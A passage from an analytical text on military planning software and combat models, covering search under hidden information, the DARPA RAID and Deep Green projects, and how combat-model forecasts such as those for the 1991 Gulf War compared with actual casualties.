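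The goals in a battle are also open to dispute, whereas chess players agree that checkmate wins. In the experiments for RAID, a DARPA program that tried to predict enemy actions in city fighting, Blue earned points for making progress, causing enemy casualties, and avoiding civilian casualties and losses to its own troops, while Red earned points for delaying Blue and causing casualties. If one plan takes the objective in two hours and loses ten vehicles, and another takes five hours and loses four, the search can't rank them until someone decides how many vehicles an hour is worth. If Red's commander weighs time and losses differently than the program assumes, his best move may differ from the one it has prepared for.

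A chess program can work out the exact result of each move from the rules, but a military program has to use a combat model to estimate what happens when a battalion attacks. The errors described in the previous section therefore affect every branch of the search. Searching more branches can make this problem worse, because the program looks for moves that score well, including those that do so only because the model is wrong.

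### Averaging over guesses

The obvious way for a program to handle hidden forces is to guess their positions, search as if the guess were true, repeat this for many guesses and average the values. This is quick and lets programmers reuse a search built for games like chess, but it contains an error that more guesses won't remove.

Suppose the enemy is equally likely to be in the north or the south. Blue can follow a safe plan that scores 0.7, or it can wait and choose north or south later. If it waits, it scores 1 for choosing the side where the enemy is and 0 otherwise. Blue will get no new information before it chooses.

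Whether a guess puts the enemy in the north or the south, the search has Blue wait and then go there, for a value of 1. The average is 1.0, so the program recommends waiting. But when the time comes to move, Blue still won't know where the enemy is and will be right half the time. Waiting is therefore worth only 0.5, less than the 0.7 Blue could have had safely.

Ian Frank and David Basin, who studied the problem in the card game bridge in the 1990s, named it strategy fusion. The program has fused two strategies, "go north" and "go south", into one that Blue can't follow without seeing what is hidden.

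The same error makes reconnaissance look worthless. Suppose Blue can send a scout who will certainly find the enemy, but doing so subtracts 0.05 from Blue's score. Waiting with a scout is really worth 0.95, which makes it the best choice. The program also rates it at 0.95, but rates waiting without a scout at 1.0, so it never sends one. A similar error hides the value of feints. If the search gives Red the same full view of each guessed position, Red is never fooled, and the downstream crossing in the staff's table gets no benefit from the feint at the bridge.

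Waiting is sometimes right. If a less reliable scout reports the correct side with probability r and using it carries no penalty, waiting is worth r, which beats the safe plan when r is above 0.7. When a program recommends delay, staff can ask what Blue will learn by waiting and how reliable that information will be.

### Methods for imperfect information

To avoid strategy fusion, a program must tie each decision to what the player can observe. Game theorists call a group of positions that look identical to a player an information set. Blue must make the same choice, or use the same random mix of choices, at every position in the set. Blue can't tell "enemy in the north" from "enemy in the south", so both belong to one information set, and Blue's plan can't go north in one and south in the other.

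Counterfactual regret minimization, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007, finds good strategies under this restriction. The program plays against itself over many rounds. At each information set it calculates each action's regret, which is how much better that action would have done than the program's current mix of actions. It averages this difference over the hidden positions, weighting each by how likely chance and the opponent's play are to produce it. The program adds up the regrets across rounds and then favours actions with large positive totals. Its final strategy is the average of its strategies over all the rounds.

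In the example, the program might begin by splitting evenly between the safe plan, which scores 0.7, and waiting, which scores 0.5, for an average of 0.6. The safe plan then has a regret of +0.1 and waiting has −0.1, so the program chooses the safe plan in the next round. If Blue had leaned towards the north in its later choice, a Red player free to choose his position would have moved south, and the regrets would have pushed Blue back towards an even split. The calculation never gives waiting a value of 1.0.

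Zinkevich and colleagues proved that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the averaged strategies approach an equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. The result requires a complete description of the game, and the amount of calculation grows with the number of information sets.

These methods had their best-known successes in poker. In 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Its successor Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019, even though the proof about equilibrium doesn't cover games with more than two players.

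Stratego is closer to war than chess is, because each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. DeepMind's DeepNash, which learned by playing itself and used no tree search, won 84% of its games against expert humans on an online site in 2022. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (2025), by Samuel Sokota and colleagues, describes a program that also searches during play. It reached a level far above the best humans, and its training cost a few thousand dollars.

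Stratego's rules, though, settle many things that are uncertain about a real enemy. A player doesn't know where the opposing marshal is but knows that there is exactly one, and that it beats every piece except a spy that attacks it or a bomb. Both players have the same goal, to capture the other's flag. A program can play millions of practice games under the real game's exact rules and learn from the correct result of each. A brigade staff may not know whether Red has a second reserve, and it can practice against this enemy only in its own simulation.

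Equilibrium play can also be too cautious. Kott and Ownby (2015), in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, warn that culture, doctrine and psychology may lead an enemy to make a move quite different from his theoretically best one. An equilibrium strategy protects Blue against the best move but may do little to exploit a likely mistake. Preparing for that mistake gives Blue a larger advantage if the enemy makes it, at the risk of greater losses if he doesn't.

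### Linguistic Geometry in RAID

Simple rules can produce a plan that looks like the result of deep search. CADET, an Army planning tool that came before RAID, turned a commander's sketch into a plan of up to 500 actions in about 20 seconds on a laptop. It used rules that paired actions with reactions, and it never compared alternative moves. For example, if a Blue unit was to pass through friendly lines within range of enemy artillery, one rule added an artillery strike, which triggered another rule that added a Blue response. Officers who reviewed the plans thought the plans accounted for enemy actions several moves ahead, but Kott and Ownby describe this as largely an illusion.

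RAID, which began in 2004, was meant to do the searching that CADET left out. Its first problem was a company fighting small teams of irregulars in a city. Kott and Ownby (2005), in *Tools for Real-Time Anticipation of Enemy Actions in Tactical Ground Operations*, estimate that this problem has more than 10^8,000 possibilities, compared with 10^32 for chess. Most estimates for chess are higher, but all are far below the figure for RAID, and ordinary pruning could not make a tree that large searchable.

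One of RAID's methods, Linguistic Geometry, shrinks the problem before searching it. The mathematician Boris Stilman developed the approach, which works in these steps:

1. The algorithm takes one Blue goal and one Blue unit and builds several sequences of actions by which the unit could reach the goal.
2. It builds the countermoves with which Red could stop those sequences.
3. It builds Blue's answers to the countermoves, and so on.
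4. It groups the sequences into a cluster and repeats the process for other goals and units.
5. It searches for the best combination of clusters.

At the river, one goal might be to get the engineers to the far bank. The cluster would contain their possible routes, Red's artillery fire on the bridging site, the road by which Red's reserve could arrive, and Blue's means of silencing the guns and blocking the road. If 20 teams have ten possible moves each, they have 10²⁰ joint moves in one turn, but an algorithm that has built 12 clusters and only needs to decide which to pursue has 4,096 combinations to consider.

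This shortcut works only if the clusters contain the moves that matter. If nobody has entered into the program that Red could open a dam upstream, no cluster will include a flood, and a longer search won't find one. Linguistic Geometry needs fewer hand-written rules than CADET because it derives many moves from terrain and weapon ranges, but it still needs a description of what units can do.

RAID handled hidden information by keeping separate "worldviews" for the two sides, so that it could predict what Red would do given what Red could see. This at least makes a feint possible, because Red can be wrong. A separate part of RAID looked for deception by Red, based on what Blue had observed, what Red would give up to attempt a deception and how much Red would gain if it worked. If the reserve appeared to be staying at the bridge, for example, the program could estimate how much Red would gain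 if Blue believed that it was.

RAID's first tests hardly involved this problem, because both sides received the full state of the battle. Red could still feint, but it couldn't hide a unit. Under those conditions, small staffs with the program scored about as well as larger staffs without it. DARPA planned to restrict Blue in the second phase to what its troops observed, and to add sensors and decoys in the third.

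### Deep Green

While RAID searched during the fight, Deep Green was supposed to do much of the searching beforehand, keep the results and update them as events unfolded. Its manager, Colonel John Surdu, wanted fewer surprises, which he described as points in battle at which the commander has no options left. Most planning tools generated options for people to choose from, but in Deep Green, according to AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead*, people would generate the options and the software would explore where they led.

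The design had three main parts. Commander's Associate turned a hand-drawn sketch and spoken comments into a plan. Blitzkrieg simulated Blue's options against those of other sides and produced a range of outcomes. If two forces met, one might collapse, one might withdraw, or both might suffer heavy losses and regroup. Blitzkrieg was to follow each possibility instead of averaging them. Crystal Ball arranged these futures in a graph, compared them with reports from the battle and updated their likelihoods.

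*A Multi Threaded and Resolution Approach to Simulated Futures Evaluation*, by Pratt, Franceschini and colleagues, describes one version of the graph, built by the contractor SAIC. A plan begins as a single chain of tasks. Each task has a stopping condition, such as a time, a line on the map or contact with the enemy. During simulation the chain splits wherever a unit could turn left or right at a junction or might meet the enemy, and each link stores the probability of taking it. The graph can loop, as when troops clear a building, the enemy returns and they have to clear it again. It can also contain dead ends, from which no further task leads to the goal.

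At each point where the simulation could branch, the program could continue without branching, stop simulating that line, or choose how detailed a model to use for what came next. It used the most computation on the most likely futures.

A simple calculation shows how an update might work. Suppose the graph gives a 0.2 chance that Red's reserve is heading downstream, towards Blue's real crossing. A drone then reports tanks on the downstream road. Such a report would arrive 60% of the time if the reserve were going there and 10% of the time if it weren't. The new chance is

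(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6

Deep Green would now prompt the commander to prepare for a defended far bank while there was still time. But if Red can use decoys on that road to make the report equally likely wherever the reserve has gone, the chance should stay at 0.2. A reliable update therefore requires a good estimate of how often Red fakes the evidence.

Pratt and Franceschini (2009), in *Use of Modeling and Simulation in Time-Critical Planning/Replanning*, proposed a way to limit how much a program recomputes when a report arrives. If the report confirmed the data the system already held, the plan would continue. If it was new or contradictory, the program would rerun only the parts of the graph that depended on it. Each piece of data would carry a confidence level and an expiry date, because after several hours a precise satellite fix on a vehicle is little better than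 a soldier's rough sighting. They wanted a person to make any change to the plan.

Deep Green was meant to prevent surprise, but it pruned unlikely futures and used its computing on likely ones. An enemy who wants to surprise Blue will look for a move that Blue considers unlikely. Red's options also came mainly from Blue's own staff. DARPA wrote in the original solicitation, quoted in Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA's Commander's Aid*, that "leaders from the field generally do not want machine-generated courses of action", and DARPA expected early automatic options to be variations on human ones.

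DARPA's budget papers record how the project ended. The table gives spending in millions of dollars as each year's papers reported or planned it.

| Fiscal year | Papers of February 2010 | Papers of February 2011 | Papers of February 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 10.9 | – | – |
| 2010 | 19.3 (planned) | 15.8 | – |
| 2011 | 17.7 (planned) | 13.7 (planned) | 5.6 |
| 2012 | – | 4.2 (planned) | none |

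DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010) includes plans to test Deep Green in 2011 in exercises against "a live, intelligent enemy" and to finish moving it into the Army's command systems the same year. The 2011 exhibit reports tests with military operators in simulations, with the exercises against a live enemy postponed until 2012. Funding had stopped by the 2012 exhibit, which states that the project was complete and that its technologies went to the Army, but lists only virtual exercises for the final year.

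Deep Green produced a working prototype but ended sooner, and with less money, than DARPA had planned. Its sketching tool has the clearest later history. Under the name Sketch-Thru-Plan, it went to Army and Marine Corps organisations that used it to draw up plans for exercises. The tool recognises speech and drawn symbols. It doesn't forecast the battle itself, but it can pass a plan to LG-RAID, a simulator that grew out of the RAID work. Estimating the likelihood of different outcomes was the capability that set Deep Green apart, but the budget papers give no figures on how often those estimates proved right.

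### What a deadline does

Extra time adds little depth to the search. With 30 choices a turn, looking one turn further takes 30 times as long, so a staff that gives the program an hour instead of two minutes gains only one turn. Ideal pruning would increase the gain to about two turns. Most programs search one turn ahead, then two, then three, and keep the latest answer, so they can always produce a recommendation when time runs out, but it looks much the same whether they searched three turns ahead or eight.

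The less time a program has to search, the more its recommendation depends on the evaluation function. Suppose it is comparing a rush across a bridge with a slower crossing at a ford, and has time to search three turns ahead. By the third turn, a battalion has rushed the bridge with few losses, and the function, which counts vehicles on the far bank, scores the position 0.8. The ford scores 0.6. On the fourth turn, Red's artillery destroys the bridge behind the battalion, and the score for the rush drops to 0.3. The program therefore recommends the bridge if it stops after three turns, but the ford if it searches one more. Chess programmers call this the horizon effect. It can also lead a program to choose pointless delaying moves, because they push a coming loss beyond the depth at which the search stops.

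A less obvious problem with pruning is that the omissions compound over successive turns. Suppose that, to save time, the program keeps only Red's most likely responses at each turn, and these have a combined probability of 90%. After four Red turns, the remaining lines have a combined probability of 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If the program then reports probabilities for those lines that add up to 100%, it ignores the other third, and a clever enemy is more likely than chance would suggest to choose one of the omitted lines.

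The targets for both DARPA projects became harder in this respect. RAID had to look at least 30 minutes ahead within 300 seconds in its first phase, and at least five hours ahead within 30 seconds in its third. The third phase therefore required ten times the look-ahead in a tenth of the time, on a larger problem. Deep Green's first target was to analyse three options for friendly and enemy forces in under 30 minutes, and its last was to do so in three minutes. If each side has three options, there are nine pairings, so the three-minute target leaves 20 seconds for each pairing and all the futures that branch from it.

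Searching in advance, as Deep Green was meant to, gets much of this work done before anyone is waiting for an answer. It helps as long as the battle stays close to a future already in the graph. When Red does something the graph doesn't contain, the program has to start a new search with only the minutes that remain, so it looks the fewest turns ahead when the staff has no plan of its own to fall back on. As a safeguard, the program can display its recommendation at each depth, which takes little extra work. If it has recommended the ford at every depth since the second turn, a little more time would probably not have changed the answer, but if it switched from the bridge to the ford in the last few seconds, searching another turn might switch it back.

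## How have combat models' forecasts compared with real battles?

Simulations and search programs both depend on a combat model. Analysts can test the model by entering the starting conditions of a past battle and comparing its result with the real one, or by publishing a forecast before a war and comparing it with what happens. They have dozens of past battles to use, but they already know how those battles ended. Forecasts avoid that problem, but wars are few and armies seldom publish their estimates.

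### Dupuy's models and past battles

Trevor Dupuy's force-score models have the longest public record of testing. His organisation built the first, the Quantified Judgment Model, from 60 engagements of the Second World War and tested it in 1973 on 21 more. *Validating Trevor Dupuy's Combat Models* (Lawrence, 2010) reports that it was 95% accurate on those 21. Christopher Lawrence, who heads the Dupuy Institute, adds in a note that it is unclear what the 95% measures. He suspects that it is the share of winners the model got right, and that Dupuy's staff calculated it after correcting the model using the results of the same test. If so, the figure measures how well the corrected model fits the battles used to correct it.

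A larger test followed in 1979, on 66 engagements.

| Output | Result |
|---|---|
| Winner | right in about 85% of engagements |
| Rate of movement | error of 15% |
| Personnel casualties | error of 40% or less |
| Tank losses | error of about 80% |

Lawrence attributes the tank error to a mismatch between the inputs, which counted all kinds of armoured vehicle, and the recorded losses, which counted only tanks. The 80% error is therefore weaker evidence against the model's theory, but a staff using the model that year would still have received the wrong number. The casualty error matters more for a commander comparing plans. If the 14% loss projected for the downstream crossing were off by 40%, the true figure could be from about 8% to 20%.

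The test also overlapped with earlier work on the model. Of the 66 engagements, 35 came from the set used in 1973. Another 26 came from the 1973 Middle East war, and Lawrence counts them as new. But he also reports that between 1973 and 1979 Dupuy's staff had tested the model's formulas and factor values against all 33 significant engagements of that war. Most of the 26 were probably among those 33. If all of them were, only five of the 66 engagements had played no part in earlier work. Dupuy's own organisation ran the test and never issued a formal report on it.

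### The 1996 test

By the mid-1990s the Dupuy Institute was using the newer Tactical Numerical Deterministic Model for fights between battalions, units of several hundred soldiers, though only one engagement in the original database was that small. In *Validating A Combat Model (Part V)*, Lawrence (1997) describes how he and Susan Rich tested the model on 76 battalion-level engagements from the First World War to the 1980s.

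Rich ran the model twice for each battle. The first run treated the soldiers on both sides as equally effective. The testers compared its result with the real one to calculate a combat effectiveness value, a measure of how much better one side fought than its strength, weapons and circumstances would explain. They used that value in the second run. The model picked the right winner in 68% of the first runs and 84% of the second.

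The 84% is therefore not a forecasting score, because each second run contained information from the result it was supposed to predict. At Hill 142 in 1918, US Marines attacked German defenders and won. The model's first run gave the battle to the Germans. The Dupuy Institute reports that the Marines won the second run, once the testers had given them an effectiveness value of 1.5. An officer planning that attack would have had only the first answer, unless he already knew from other battles how well the Marines fought. (Hindsight did not always help. In three of the battles from the two world wars, the first run was right and the second was wrong.)

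The 68% from the model's first run is the fairer figure, but it represents only one more correct answer than always predicting a win for the larger side. The larger side won 51 of the 76 battles, or 67%.

| Period | Battles | Larger side won | Model right on second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | 23 | 74% | about 70% |
| Second World War | 23 | 87% | about 80% |
| After 1945 | 30 | 47% | 97% |

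For both world wars, predicting that the larger force would win was more accurate than using the model, even after the testers had supplied the effectiveness values. The model was more accurate only for the later wars, in which small, well-trained forces often defeated larger ones and the effectiveness values indicated which force was better trained.

Lawrence points out that Dupuy had not designed the model for the First World War. Excluding those battles, he counts the model as right in 75% of cases on the first run and 90% on the second. Betting on the larger side would have been right in 64% of the remaining 53 battles, so the first run got about six more battles right than a head count would have, a modest improvement for a model with so many inputs.

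He also wrote that the second run would be meaningless unless the effectiveness values were fairly consistent for the same armies from one battle to the next. He found some consistency, with American forces averaging 1.6 against North Vietnamese regulars and 1.8 against the Viet Cong. If such values are stable, a staff can take them from past battles and use them to forecast the next one.

This defence is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. One average comes from three battles and the other from six. The Institute also had some freedom in calculating the values. For the Americans at Medeah Farm in 1918, the model returned a value of 8.065. One way of reconciling that with the separate German value gave 4.13, and the Institute's customary way gave 1.58. Lawrence wrote that he was dissatisfied with the procedure. A cleaner test would have calculated the values from half of the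 battles and used them to predict the other half.

Later tests came closer to this, because the testers chose one value for a whole campaign. In 2005 the Institute used 2.5 for engagements at Kursk, the 1943 tank battle. In 2006 it tested the model on more of the Kursk fighting and used 3.0. Lawrence says the earlier results influenced the change.

Lawrence gives several reasons to regard the 1996 test as independent. Various historians had assembled the data for other purposes. Rich did the runs, Lawrence did the evaluation, and neither had helped design the model. No client or manager had asked for the work, and Dupuy, who had died the year before, could not influence it. The Institute published the results in full. But Lawrence concedes that the test "was not truly independent", since the Institute sold the model and employed the people testing it.

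Two further details weaken the case. Lawrence states that nobody adjusted the model beforehand, yet the testers multiplied all First World War casualties by four because they knew the figures would not fit otherwise. They also used whatever battles were conveniently available. Of the 74 engagements originally chosen, analysts had already used 37 to develop or run one of Dupuy's models.

The historical records also contain errors. Niklas Zetterling of the Swedish War College checked the primary sources for about 15 of the Italian battles that Dupuy's early work drew on. The Dupuy Institute accepts that one of the mistakes he found had slightly inflated the German effectiveness value, while a corrected count of artillery pieces would shift it in the opposite direction.

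Despite these faults, such a record is rare. Lawrence knew of no Pentagon combat model that had been validated more than once, and he wrote that most had never been validated.

### Numbers and losses

Simpler rules have done worse. Many planners have used some version of a three-to-one rule to estimate losses, but the versions contradict each other. A 1958 US Army manual implies that an attacker who outnumbers the defender three to one loses a third as many soldiers as the defender. At the same odds, both sides lose equal numbers in a 1967 version for tanks. In a 1992 version from the research organisation RAND, both sides lose the same fraction of their forces, so the attacker loses three times as many.

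Lawrence plotted the ratio of forces against the ratio of losses for 243 battles fought between 1600 and 1900, and for 628 engagements between 1904 and 1991. None of the three versions matched either set. Only one of the 628 modern engagements came near the point where the RAND version predicts equal fractional losses. He concluded that numbers are one of several influences on who wins, and that who wins then affects the losses. A formula that calculates losses directly from numbers leaves out the effect of who wins.

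Lanchester's equations, too, calculate losses directly from force sizes. According to The Dupuy Institute, they failed when analysts tested them on the Ardennes and Kursk campaigns. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025), which builds on Lanchester's work, also describes simulations of specific historical battles as unsatisfactory and attributes the mismatch to chance events. But *Combat Models and Historical Data*, a 1966 article on the American Civil War, found some support for simple mathematical models, along with problems. It began by criticizing analysts for making comparatively little effort to test the theory against data.

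### The Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. A US-led coalition began bombing on 17 January 1991, attacked on the ground on 24 February and stopped 100 hours later. Several analysts had published casualty estimates before the fighting, so the Gulf War is the best-documented case of forecasting a conventional war.

Dupuy and Joshua Epstein, then at the Brookings Institution, derived their figures from combat models. Two political scientists used other methods. Barry Posen applied casualty rates from Normandy in 1944 and from Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973, while John Mearsheimer compared the quality of the two armies and used his judgement. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* compares these estimates. The Center for Defense Information, a private group critical of the war, expected at least 10,000 deaths, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doomsday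 for War Forecasts*. The US commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, later revealed a worst-case estimate of 20,000 killed or wounded. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Was Ready for 20,000 Casualties* reported that estimate alongside the actual losses.

| Forecast of US losses | Killed | Killed and wounded | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dupuy, testimony in December 1990 | under 500 | up to 2,000 | combat model and historical data |
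| Dupuy, book in January 1991 | 590 | 3,337 | combat model and historical data |
| Epstein | 1,049 to 4,136 | 3,000 to 16,000 | combat model |
| Posen | 1,000 in the milder case | 4,000 to 10,000 | rates from earlier wars |
| Mearsheimer | under 1,000 | – | judgement |
| Center for Defense Information | at least 10,000 | – | analysts' estimate, no model named |
| US command, worst case | 7,000 | 20,000 | staff planning with simulations and loss tables |
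| **Actual combat losses** | **147** | **504** | |

Epstein's best case was about seven times the actual number of deaths, and the command's worst case was about 40 times the actual number of casualties. Official counts differ a little, with other tallies ranging from 102 to 148 killed and from 417 to 467 wounded, but this doesn't change any of the comparisons.

Schwarzkopf's staff used the command's figure, unlike the others, to decide how many hospital beds to provide, and they had 18,000 ready in 65 facilities. Planning beds for a bad outcome is sensible because a shortage kills people and a surplus mostly wastes money, so the figure was not a failed forecast just because the worst case didn't happen. But the number leaked early, and the public took it as a prediction. *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (Anderson, 2020), a US Army monograph, describes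 the effects of the high estimates. The Army called up all or part of 24 reserve hospital units, and newspapers reported an order for 16,000 body bags while Congress was debating whether the war would become another Vietnam.

Third Army, the headquarters that planned the ground war, also expected 20,000 casualties, and in only five days. Its staff had simulations and a set of printed tables to work from. One table in an Army manual, based on past wars, gives a division attacking a fortified zone battle losses of 6.3% on the first day and 3.2% on each day after that. Over five days this comes to

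6.3 + 4 × 3.2 = 19.1%

so 100,000 soldiers in the attacking divisions would suffer about 19,000 casualties. The arithmetic is simple and the percentages came from real wars. The table contains no entry for an enemy who surrenders.

Some of the early estimates were also for a different battle from the one fought. The Dupuy Institute thinks they very likely assumed a frontal attack into Kuwait by a single Army corps. Partly because of the casualties this might cause, the Bush administration approved a plan in which two corps swung around the Iraqi flank. The actual casualties can't show whether estimates for the abandoned plan were accurate. But the change of plan doesn't excuse Third Army's figure, which was still in use in mid-February, long after the new plan was approved.

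### Which assumptions failed

Dupuy's forecast is the most instructive because he published so much of it. The Dupuy Institute's *The Sad Story Of The Captured Iraqi DESERT STORM Documents* reproduces his casualty estimates for five plans. They ranged from between 380 and 630 for bombing alone to between 5,335 and 16,645 for a frontal assault. The lowest estimate for any plan with a ground attack was 1,451, more than twice the highest official count of actual casualties.

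The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* reviews the forecast's inputs, including troop numbers. Dupuy credited Iraq with 480,000 troops in the area and the coalition with 435,000. A US Air Force survey published in 1993 put the Iraqi army there at 336,000 in January 1991, because units were under strength and many soldiers were on leave. During the bombing that followed, 25% to 30% of the troops deserted and about 10% became casualties. That left 200,000 to 220,000 demoralised soldiers facing about 540,000 coalition troops. Dupuy had assumed the coalition would be slightly outnumbered, but it outnumbered the Iraqis by about 2.6 to 1.

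Better intelligence might have corrected the January figure, but estimates still differed after the war, when Schwarzkopf told Congress that Iraq had had 623,000 soldiers in the theatre, nearly twice the number in the later Air Force survey. In December, nobody could have counted the soldiers who deserted later.

In a March 1991 review of his forecast, Dupuy wrote that he had underestimated the effect of the bombing on Iraqi ground forces, the surprise the coalition achieved and the superiority of its troops. All three errors concern how hard the Iraqis would resist. After weeks of air attack, most Iraqi units were looking for a chance to surrender, and the Iraqis never fired the chemical shells that American commanders feared most.

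Epstein's defence was that the Iraqis had not resisted, and "if the war doesn't happen, the model doesn't apply". That is a fair description of his model, which calculated the losses in a fight. But the forecast alone was of little use to a president deciding whether to attack, because he would also have needed to know how likely the Iraqis were to fight at all, which the model could not estimate.

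People have drawn opposite lessons about method from the 1991 Gulf War. Newspapers singled out Mearsheimer, who had used no model. Anderson argues for numerical methods like Dupuy's, citing a figure of 540 casualties that differs by only 4% from the Pentagon count he uses. But that figure was produced after the war by adjusting Dupuy's forecast of 3,337 casualties to fit a five-day ground campaign, which Dupuy had not predicted. The adjustment also treats losses as nearly proportional to time, which the Dupuy Institute says is wrong for short battles.

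The case for judgement is not much stronger. The forecast of "fewer than 1,000 killed" was so loose that it would have been correct even if 900 Americans had died. In his December testimony Dupuy had set a tighter limit of 500, which was also correct, but a month later he published higher figures. He also expected the war to last about 42 days, which was almost exactly right, but nobody had foreseen 38 days of bombing followed by four days of ground combat.

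Every forecaster who gave a numerical range for total casualties set it too high, whether they used a model or rates from earlier wars. They had all assumed that the enemy would stand and fight.

### Later wars

The Dupuy Institute counts the Gulf War forecast as the first of three correct casualty predictions. The second was for the American deployment to Bosnia in 1995. A senior Army research office had told the Pentagon's Joint Staff that no method existed for predicting losses in such an operation. The third, made in 2004, was for the insurgency in Iraq. The head of another research organisation told the Institute that its estimate was too high, and that the United States would have fewer than 2,000 killed and leave within a couple of years. More than 4,000 Americans had died by the time US forces left at the end of 2011. The Bosnia and Iraq estimates were computed from statistics on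 earlier operations of the same kind, not by simulating battles.

The Institute acknowledges that three successes prove little. If each prediction had even odds of being right, all three would be right by luck one time in eight. A knowledgeable person who was right two times in three would get all three right about 30% of the time. The first success is also doubtful, because the Gulf War estimates were several times too high.

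Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution estimated that the 2003 invasion of Iraq would kill between roughly 100 and 5,000 American troops. He relied on comparisons with earlier battles and on his own judgement. About 140 had died when President Bush declared major combat over on 1 May. That number fell within the range, but the upper figure was 50 times the lower, and the estimate did not cover the years of insurgency that caused most of the deaths.

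In early February 2022, according to press reports, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full Russian invasion. The reports described this as an official assessment and mentioned no combat model. Russian troops reached the outskirts of the city but failed to take it, and they withdrew about five weeks after the invasion began.

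Analysts expected too much resistance from the Iraqis in 1991 and too little from the Ukrainians in 2022, so a general correction, such as halving every casualty estimate, would not have fixed both errors. In each case, the analysts knew roughly what weapons the defenders had but misjudged how well the defenders would fight with them.

### The "base of sand"

The failures of 1991 would not have surprised some people who built combat models. In *The Base of Sand Problem*, Davis and Blumenthal (1991) called the Pentagon's approach to developing and using these models "fatally flawed". They drafted the paper in March 1990, after a workshop of scientists who had built such models, and last revised it in mid-February 1991, before the ground war.

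Critics mainly objected that the Pentagon spent heavily on computers and displays and very little on finding out how combat works. Military organisations often accepted a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one, only faster. Some detailed simulations predicted loss rates far higher than any historians had recorded. When NATO officials asked in 1989 how few divisions could still defend their front, analysts gave answers from 15 to 45 without at first mentioning that they disagreed. In November 1990, when an attack on Iraqi forces was under discussion, most of the models in use had been built to study American forces on the defensive.

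Davis and Blumenthal praised Dupuy's historical work as an exception. They also identified the problem that later arose in the 1996 test. They wrote that raw numbers do not explain who won past battles, but that the results make sense once a model accounts for terrain, preparation and troop quality. Analysts may not know those values beforehand, so a model can be better at explaining a battle afterwards than at forecasting it. Davis and Blumenthal wanted the Pentagon to create an office of military science to pay for the missing research.

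The argument resumed after The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) claimed that current simulations had the same weaknesses. In December 2018 three Army analysts, Jonathan Alt, Christopher Morey and Larry Larimer, replied in *Phalanx*, a magazine for military operations researchers. Lawrence quotes them as writing that the simulations meet strict Pentagon standards, and that models involving human behaviour are seldom suited to checks of outputs such as casualties. The parts that can be checked, such as the physics of weapons, are tested against accredited data, according to a passage in The Dupuy Institute's *Physics-based Aspects of Combat* (2019). The analysts regarded replaying a historical battle as a demonstration and "not a requirement", a phrase that The Dupuy Institute's *Historical Demonstrations?* (2019) disputes.

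The Army analysts are right that one battle can hardly test a probability, but that is a reason to test models on many battles, as Dupuy's staff did. Testing the physics is not enough to validate a model either. A firing range can establish how often a tank gun hits, but not whether the opposing crews will stay in their tanks, which is what the Gulf War forecasts got wrong. A RAND dissertation on the simulations used to choose new equipment also concluded that no current source of data adequately represents how weapons behave in combat.

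Dupuy set a stricter standard, quoted in The Dupuy Institute's *Military History and Validation of Combat Models* (2017). He would call a model validated only if it consistently reproduced the winners, losses and rates of advance of a number of historical battles. In 1997, Lawrence could name five models that had any historical validation, one of them Dupuy's. When he looked again in 2005, the only addition was his own Institute's work. He asked the Army to release its validation reports. The Institute sells a competing model, so it has an interest in this dispute, but if it is wrong, the Army could easily show that by publishing the reports.

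In a comment under the 2017 post, an unnamed reader wrote that the Army had been checking its campaign models against the 2003 invasion of Iraq since 2007. If so, the Army does more testing than its critics allowed. But that is one war, against an army that had collapsed once before, and a model tuned to it could badly underestimate an enemy that holds its ground. Another reader, who had helped develop an Army training simulation called WARSIM, said he had compared its data with historical results only occasionally because he lacked the time and staff to do more. He thought the simulation was good enough for training but did not claim that it could predict outcomes.

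Academic models have similar gaps. *Automated Support for Battle Operational–Strategic Decision-Making* (Minguela-Castro et al., 2021) says that most research on military decision-making lacks adequate experimental validation, and that most tests make unrealistic mathematical assumptions or use simple invented examples. This claim carries limited weight because it is a remark in the introduction to the paper's own model, not the result of a systematic count.

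Minguela-Castro and colleagues tested their model on the German invasion of Crete in 1941, and it matched the course of the battle almost perfectly. However, historical records did not give casualties for every stage of the fighting. The researchers filled the gaps by assuming that losses had followed Lanchester's square law, then fitted a general form of Lanchester's equations to the completed data.

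## Can a model that misjudges the result still rank the options?

Combat models have a poor record of forecasting losses, but a commander choosing between three river crossings mainly needs to know which one is best. According to *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997), few modellers claim that their models predict absolute results, but many suggest that the models are good at indicating which of two options is better.

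A model that misjudges the result can still rank the options only if its errors affect every option in much the same way and giving a side more strength never makes that side's result worse. Many models fail one or both conditions.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose a model scores plans out of 100, and each score has a typical error (standard deviation) of s points. How far the error distorts the gap between two plans depends on ρ, the correlation between their errors:

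typical error in the gap = s × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

If s is 10 and the errors are unrelated, the projected gap is typically off by about 14 points. Assuming bell-shaped errors, a plan that is actually 5 points better will come out ahead only 64% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the gap is typically off by 4.5 points, and the better plan comes out ahead 87% of the time.

Projections for two fords a kilometre apart probably share most of their errors, because both depend on the same artillery, the same defenders and the same guess about Red's morale. Projections for a rush at the bridge and a crossing downstream share fewer. Only the downstream plan depends on the feint, so misjudging the feint changes only that plan's score. The case for trusting the ranking is therefore stronger for small variations on one plan than for plans that differ in kind, where a commander has more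 to gain from good advice.

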